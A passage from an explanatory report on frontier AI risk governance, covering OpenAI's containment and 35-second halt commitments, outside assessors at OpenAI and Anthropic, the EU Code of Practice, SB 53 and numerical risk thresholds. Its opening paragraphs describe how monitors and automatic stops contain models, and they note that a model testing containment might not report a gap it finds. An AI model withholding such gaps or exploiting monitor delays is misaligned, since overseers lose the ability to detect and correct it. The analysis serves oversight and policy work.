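A developer can reasonably estimate the probability of a containment failure, because one has happened. If OpenAI had carried out 40 comparable runs and containment had failed in two of them, the estimated rate would be 5% per run, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6% to 17%. That range is wide, but it would be a useful check on a safety case whose author considered a failure "very unlikely". Estimating the chance that such a failure leads to a catastrophe is a separate and much more speculative task.

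In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards at three stages: containment during research; alignment tests and close monitoring once staff begin to use a model; and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. A model needs a review before it moves to the next stage. Frontier training now has no live internet connection, and OpenAI has its strongest models continually test the containment. These models may find gaps that people miss, but a model might have a reason not to report one, so the company also needs other kinds of testers.

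日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) adds that a run stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. For research jobs, OpenAI can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This commitment is far stronger than Barrett and colleagues' hypothetical promise to take a model offline within seven days, and an auditor could test it by timing the halt. But the 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order. If a monitor takes ten minutes to flag a problem and an employee takes twenty to decide, the model could keep running for more than half an hour. Automatic stops remove the employee's delay, but only for problems the monitors recognise.

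### What outsiders can check

METR has reviewed Anthropic's work under very different conditions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their review of the August misalignment rating "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions. This kind of review can find gaps in the reasoning, but it would not have revealed that a filter was switched off.

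To study research acceleration, METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its own findings depended on that material, and it lists the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

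That is a reasonable compromise over commercial secrets, but it means the public has to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR itself says has several plausible interpretations. A second evaluator with the same access would help show how much the findings depend on who interprets the evidence, as the ammonia-plant comparison did.

Under OpenAI's guidelines, internal oversight bodies such as its Safety and Security Committee would have access to each safety case, and auditors would have enough access to verify it. The company also intends to publish the findings of its investigations into serious incidents. In an earlier project, OpenAI had outside assessors review its methods and evidence instead of running their own tests, which it considered more productive where outsiders could not easily reproduce the work. Such assessors can confirm that the evidence supports a claim, but they are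 less likely to discover a failure the developer never considered.

On 16 November OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors have very narrow assignments, that only two of the organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research, one of the four, must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance.

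OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the arrangement, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Von Arx is mainly concerned about completeness, because employees "help you find your blind spots". The Nimrod's operators could have corrected errors in its safety case if they had known the document existed. An assessor at OpenAI would be more likely to find such an error by showing the safety case and the dissent to the engineers who run the sandbox, and asking what is wrong with them, than by only checking the documents against each other.

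## The EU Code of Practice and risk thresholds for release decisions

Anthropic and OpenAI largely chose what these reports and safety cases would contain, but in the EU they also have legal duties. The AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale harms the models could cause. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to do this. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Commission reports that most of the companies concerned have signed. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

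### From a list of risks to a decision

A company that follows the Code starts by listing risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. The company must also look for other risks, using past incidents, near misses and information about similar models. It then develops scenarios for each risk.

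Next, it tests the model, partly with open-ended tests that may reveal unexpected behaviour. It works out how each scenario could lead to harm and estimates how likely and severe that harm would be. Up to this point, the process follows Kaplan and Garrick's three questions.

The company then compares the results with acceptance criteria in its own safety framework. For the four compulsory risks, these criteria must include measurable levels of capability, called tiers, at least one of which the model has not yet reached. The company must also add a safety margin to account for later improvements in the model, tests that failed to bring out its full abilities, safeguards that someone gets around, and the past accuracy of similar assessments.

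The company may proceed only if it finds each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model as necessary, and repeat the assessment. Before release it sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report has to justify the decision. It also has to describe foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, a description NASA lacked for the Shuttle's booster joint.

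A company must approve its first framework, including the criteria for its decision, at least two weeks before release, when it may already know most of the test results. It must record and explain every later change, which would make it harder to relax a limit unnoticed.

### An estimate in words is enough

The Code allows qualitative estimates. A company can give a risk score such as "moderate", combine a probability of "unlikely" with an impact of "high", or pair a probability range in percent with a range of damage in euros.

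A company must estimate probability, but it doesn't have to compare the estimate with a numerical limit. It can define its tiers entirely by capability, and including risk estimates in them is optional. It could rate an attack "unlikely", find that the model is below its top tier, and declare the risk acceptable without stating how unlikely the attack is. It would still have to explain why staying within the tiers keeps the risk acceptable. Buhl and colleagues' sketch involved the same difficult step, because a list of capability red lines had to support a numerical claim.

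The methods behind the estimate must be at least "state of the art", which the glossary defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". Best practice is what the companies accept as the best available, so a company can't defend a weak method just by showing that its competitors use it. But the definition doesn't specify which methods qualify, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what counts as state of the art in AI risk modelling.

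The AI Office can ask a company to justify its choice of method. Suppose a company rates an AI-enabled ransomware attack "unlikely" although researchers have published a numerical model of such attacks. The company could reasonably reply that the researchers advise against basing decisions on the model's exact figures. It would have more trouble explaining why it had not used the model to compare safeguards.

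### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require safeguards, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

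The AI Office prefers to begin with technical discussions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and put extra questions to companies whose models pose systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

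By late November the Commission was still gathering information. It had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and how they had changed their risk assessments in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged the EU to move on to evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to become able to verify companies' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

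### OpenAI's three tiers

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to address both the EU Code and California's law on frontier AI. The framework covers the Code's four compulsory risks. OpenAI says that it estimates the severity and probability of harm for three of them and is still developing an approach to the fourth, manipulation.

In practice, OpenAI makes these estimates largely by assigning a tier that describes what a model can do. For biological and chemical weapons, a Tier 2 model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and a Tier 3 model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. These tiers are useful, but they aren't probabilities. A Tier 2 model would be in the same tier whether it was available to 1,000 vetted scientists or to everyone, although making it available to everyone would almost certainly carry more risk.

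To allow for uncertainty, OpenAI treats test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, and it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. The final decision on whether a model has reached a tier is a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence. OpenAI then accepts the remaining risk if it is within "acceptable levels", for which the framework gives no number.

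The public framework also appears to fall short of the Code in two places. It has no tiers for manipulation, although the Code requires them for all four compulsory risks. Its top cyber tier, Tier 3, has almost the same definition as the "Critical" level that Astra reached in September. If Astra is in Tier 3, OpenAI needs a fourth cyber tier, because the Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached. The AI Office has the right to see the unredacted framework, which may contain more.

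### More than 50 deaths or a billion dollars

California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by the size of the harm, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's definition uses the same figures but mentions only deaths and financial losses. An attack that killed 10 people and seriously injured 200 would meet the legal definition but not OpenAI's stated example, which OpenAI presents as only one part of its definition.

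SB 53 specifies how much harm counts as catastrophic but not how likely that harm must be before a company has to act. The EU Code requires an estimate of likelihood but sets no amount of harm. A company could combine the two in a rule such as "we will not release a model if its yearly chance of contributing materially to an incident that SB 53 counts as catastrophic is above one in 10,000". Neither SB 53 nor the Code requires such a rule, and the rule would still be incomplete.

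The rule leaves unclear whether the limit applies to each model or to all models combined. If it applies to each model, and ten companies each release three models exactly at the limit, the combined yearly chance of such an incident is about 0.3%. The rule also has to specify whether it counts all the risk or only what the model adds to existing danger, and whether the estimate includes scenarios nobody has modelled. If the estimate is a range, the rule must specify which figure to compare with the limit. It must also specify what the company has to do if the model exceeds the limit.

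### Tolerable risk in the UK

British nuclear regulation uses two limits on the yearly risk of death for a member of the public, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024).

| Yearly risk of death | Status |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 10,000 | Unacceptable |
| Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | Tolerable if as low as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

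"As low as reasonably practicable" means the operator must keep reducing the risk, even below one in 10,000, until the cost of a further measure would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a £10 million measure would halve a yearly risk of death of one in 100,000 for 10,000 people living near a plant. It would prevent 0.05 deaths a year on average, or two over 40 years, at a cost of £5 million each. If the regulator valued preventing a death at £2 million, the cost would be two and a half times the benefit, and someone would have to judge whether that was grossly disproportionate.

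An AI developer could adopt this structure but not the figures, because the limits describe the risk to one person and relatively few people live near a nuclear plant. If an AI model exposed everyone in a country of 60 million to a one in 10,000 risk of death each year, 6,000 people would be expected to die annually.

Limits on large accidents are a closer comparison. The Dutch rule for existing chemical plants, 0.001/N², allows an accident that kills 50 or more people about once in 2.5 million years. A limit of one in 10,000 for an AI incident of that size would be 250 times less strict. A society might accept the looser limit in return for much larger benefits, but that is a political choice, and Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to make it.

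### Using risk to set capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are better in principle than capability thresholds because they directly set how much risk is too much. But they consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to be the only basis for a release decision. They propose that a company first set a risk threshold, then use a risk model to find the capabilities at which a system would exceed it, and base its decisions mainly on those capabilities. As a precedent, they cite American nuclear regulators, who use risk thresholds to work out what safety measures are adequate.

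Suppose a company wants to keep the yearly chance of a certain attack below one in 10,000, and expects 20 people a year to attempt it with the model's help. Its specialists estimate how likely each person is to succeed using models with different scores on a test.

| Test score | Chance of success per person | Yearly chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 in a million | 1 in 50,000 |
| 50% | 4 in a million | 1 in 12,500 |
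| 60% | 10 in a million | 1 in 5,000 |

The company could set its capability threshold at 50%. A model that scored 60% would need safeguards that stopped at least half of the attempts. When deciding on release, staff would only have to look at the score and the evidence for the safeguards.

The uncertainty remains. If 200 people a year attempt the attack, even a model that scores 40% exceeds the limit. The advantage is that the specialists make their estimates before anyone knows which product a low threshold would delay. Critics can also see why the threshold is 50%, and the company can recalculate it if the number of attackers changes.

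Koessler and colleagues give other reasons for setting risk thresholds. Thresholds help a company spend its safety budget consistently across different dangers, and make it harder to decide that a risk is acceptable only after seeing the estimate. They also avoid committing a company too early to particular safety measures, because they limit the risk without specifying how to reduce it. The main arguments against thresholds are that AI risks are extremely hard to estimate, that a general-purpose model has benefits as well as dangers, and that a limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them.

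The Code, published a year later, adopted part of this approach. Its tiers are capability thresholds, and a company has to explain how using them keeps risk acceptable. But the company doesn't have to set the numerical risk threshold from which Koessler and colleagues would derive those tiers. In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues found that most companies' thresholds were still qualitative or based on capability. They objected that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" are too vague to enforce consistently. OpenAI's Tier 2 for biological weapons uses a very similar phrase.

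### MIRI's criticism of company frameworks

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025), by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, made a broader criticism. The three write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, but they speak for themselves and not for MIRI as a whole. They reviewed the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found that the companies identified particular risks without estimating the total. They also found that none of the companies stated how much remaining risk it would accept or described a process for producing probabilities.

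Their clearest example is persuasion. In its policy at the time, Anthropic acknowledged the risk from highly persuasive models but left it out of its commitments because the risk was not well enough understood. In the same policy, Anthropic promised a compelling case that no threat it had failed to evaluate posed a substantial risk. To support that promise, a company would need some reason to think the risk was small, beyond saying that it doesn't understand the threat.

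Collman and colleagues want companies to publish estimates of the total risk, the reliability of their safeguards, the chance that a test misses a dangerous capability, and the remaining risk they would accept. They would accept rough figures, such as a statement that the company sees a 5% chance of catastrophe from causes it has not foreseen. They argue that even a guess to the nearest factor of ten is useful, because a 20% chance of disaster calls for different action from a 2% or 0.2% chance.

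Companies have since changed some of the criticised practices. OpenAI's 2026 framework treats test results as a lower bound on capability, and the Code requires companies to assess the risk of manipulation. But OpenAI still gives no figure for acceptable risk.

Defenders of qualitative frameworks can reply that a bad number does more harm than none. Workshop participants told Jackson and colleagues that a detailed model built on poor data may give a false sense of accuracy. Numbers are also easy to manipulate. If a risk estimate is the product of ten uncertain factors and a company shades each one down by 20%, the total falls to

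0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

of its original value. Each change might look perfectly defensible, yet together they would move a risk of one in 2,000 below a limit of one in 10,000.

This is a serious objection to basing release decisions on an estimate that the company produces and nobody checks, but it is a weaker argument for using words instead of numbers. A company that writes "low" doesn't have to skew any factors, and an outsider has nothing to recalculate. NASA's managers did harm by using a number that had no inputs, which critics could challenge no more easily than a word like "low".

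Collman and colleagues also believe that companies face intense pressure to avoid honest estimates, so publishing the estimates would not solve the problem alone. They suggest that companies could instead share them with auditors and regulators who have the skill to find errors and the power to stop the work. The AI Office has much of that power, but the Code doesn't require companies to give it the estimates.

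### One estimate and three decision rules

The decision rule matters as much as the estimate. In a final example, a company's best estimate is that a model has a one in 100,000 chance per year of contributing to a catastrophe, with a plausible range from one in a million to one in 1,000. The limit is one in 10,000, so the best estimate is a tenth of the limit and the upper bound is ten times the limit. Whether the model meets the limit depends on which of these two figures the rule uses.

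The mean depends on how likely each part of the range is. Suppose a reviewer gives a 30% chance to one in a million, 60% to one in 100,000 and 10% to one in 1,000. The mean is

(0.3 × 0.000001) + (0.6 × 0.00001) + (0.1 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000106,

which is slightly above the limit. Nearly all of it comes from the 10% chance of the worst figure. If the reviewer lowers that chance to 5% and moves the difference to the middle figure, the mean falls to about 0.000057.

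| Figure compared with the limit | Yearly risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 1 in 100,000 | Release |
| Mean, with a 5% chance of the worst figure | 1 in 18,000 | Release |
| Mean, with a 10% chance of the worst figure | 1 in 9,400 | Do not release |
| Upper bound | 1 in 1,000 | Do not release |

The best estimate is the hardest of the three to defend, because it would be the same even if the upper bound were one in 10. The mean is the right figure for predicting how many catastrophes a policy will cause. If a regulator approved 100 independent models like this one, each with a 10% chance that the worst figure is correct, it should expect about a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year, ten times what the best estimates imply.

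But the mean is very sensitive to the part of the range that analysts know least about. Here the decision changes when the chance of the worst figure passes about 9%, and few specialists could distinguish 8% from 10%. The mean would be higher still if one in 1,000 were only a 95th percentile. With a lognormal curve on each side of the best estimate, the mean would be about one in 2,000, five times the limit.

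An upper-bound rule protects the public best if companies report the bound honestly. It rewards them for research that narrows the range, but also for claiming more certainty than they have. The company in the example could pass by reporting an upper bound of one in 12,000. A workable rule would therefore specify the confidence level required for the bound and have an independent team estimate the bound. Jackson and colleagues suggest that enforcing thresholds may require upper-bound estimates, but the top of a risk model's range is an upper bound only for the scenarios the model includes.

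The EU Code's safety margin could determine which figure to use, but the Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate". The best estimate of one in 100,000 would just pass with a tenfold margin, but a hundredfold margin would stop the release. The Code also calls for companies to consider how accurate similar assessments have been, and the teams at the ammonia plant often differed by more than a factor of ten in their estimates of accident frequency.

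The company could also choose a limited release, such as offering the model only to vetted users. If this reduces the risk tenfold, whichever figure in the range is true, the higher of the two means falls to about one in 94,000, well below the limit, and the upper bound to exactly one in 10,000.
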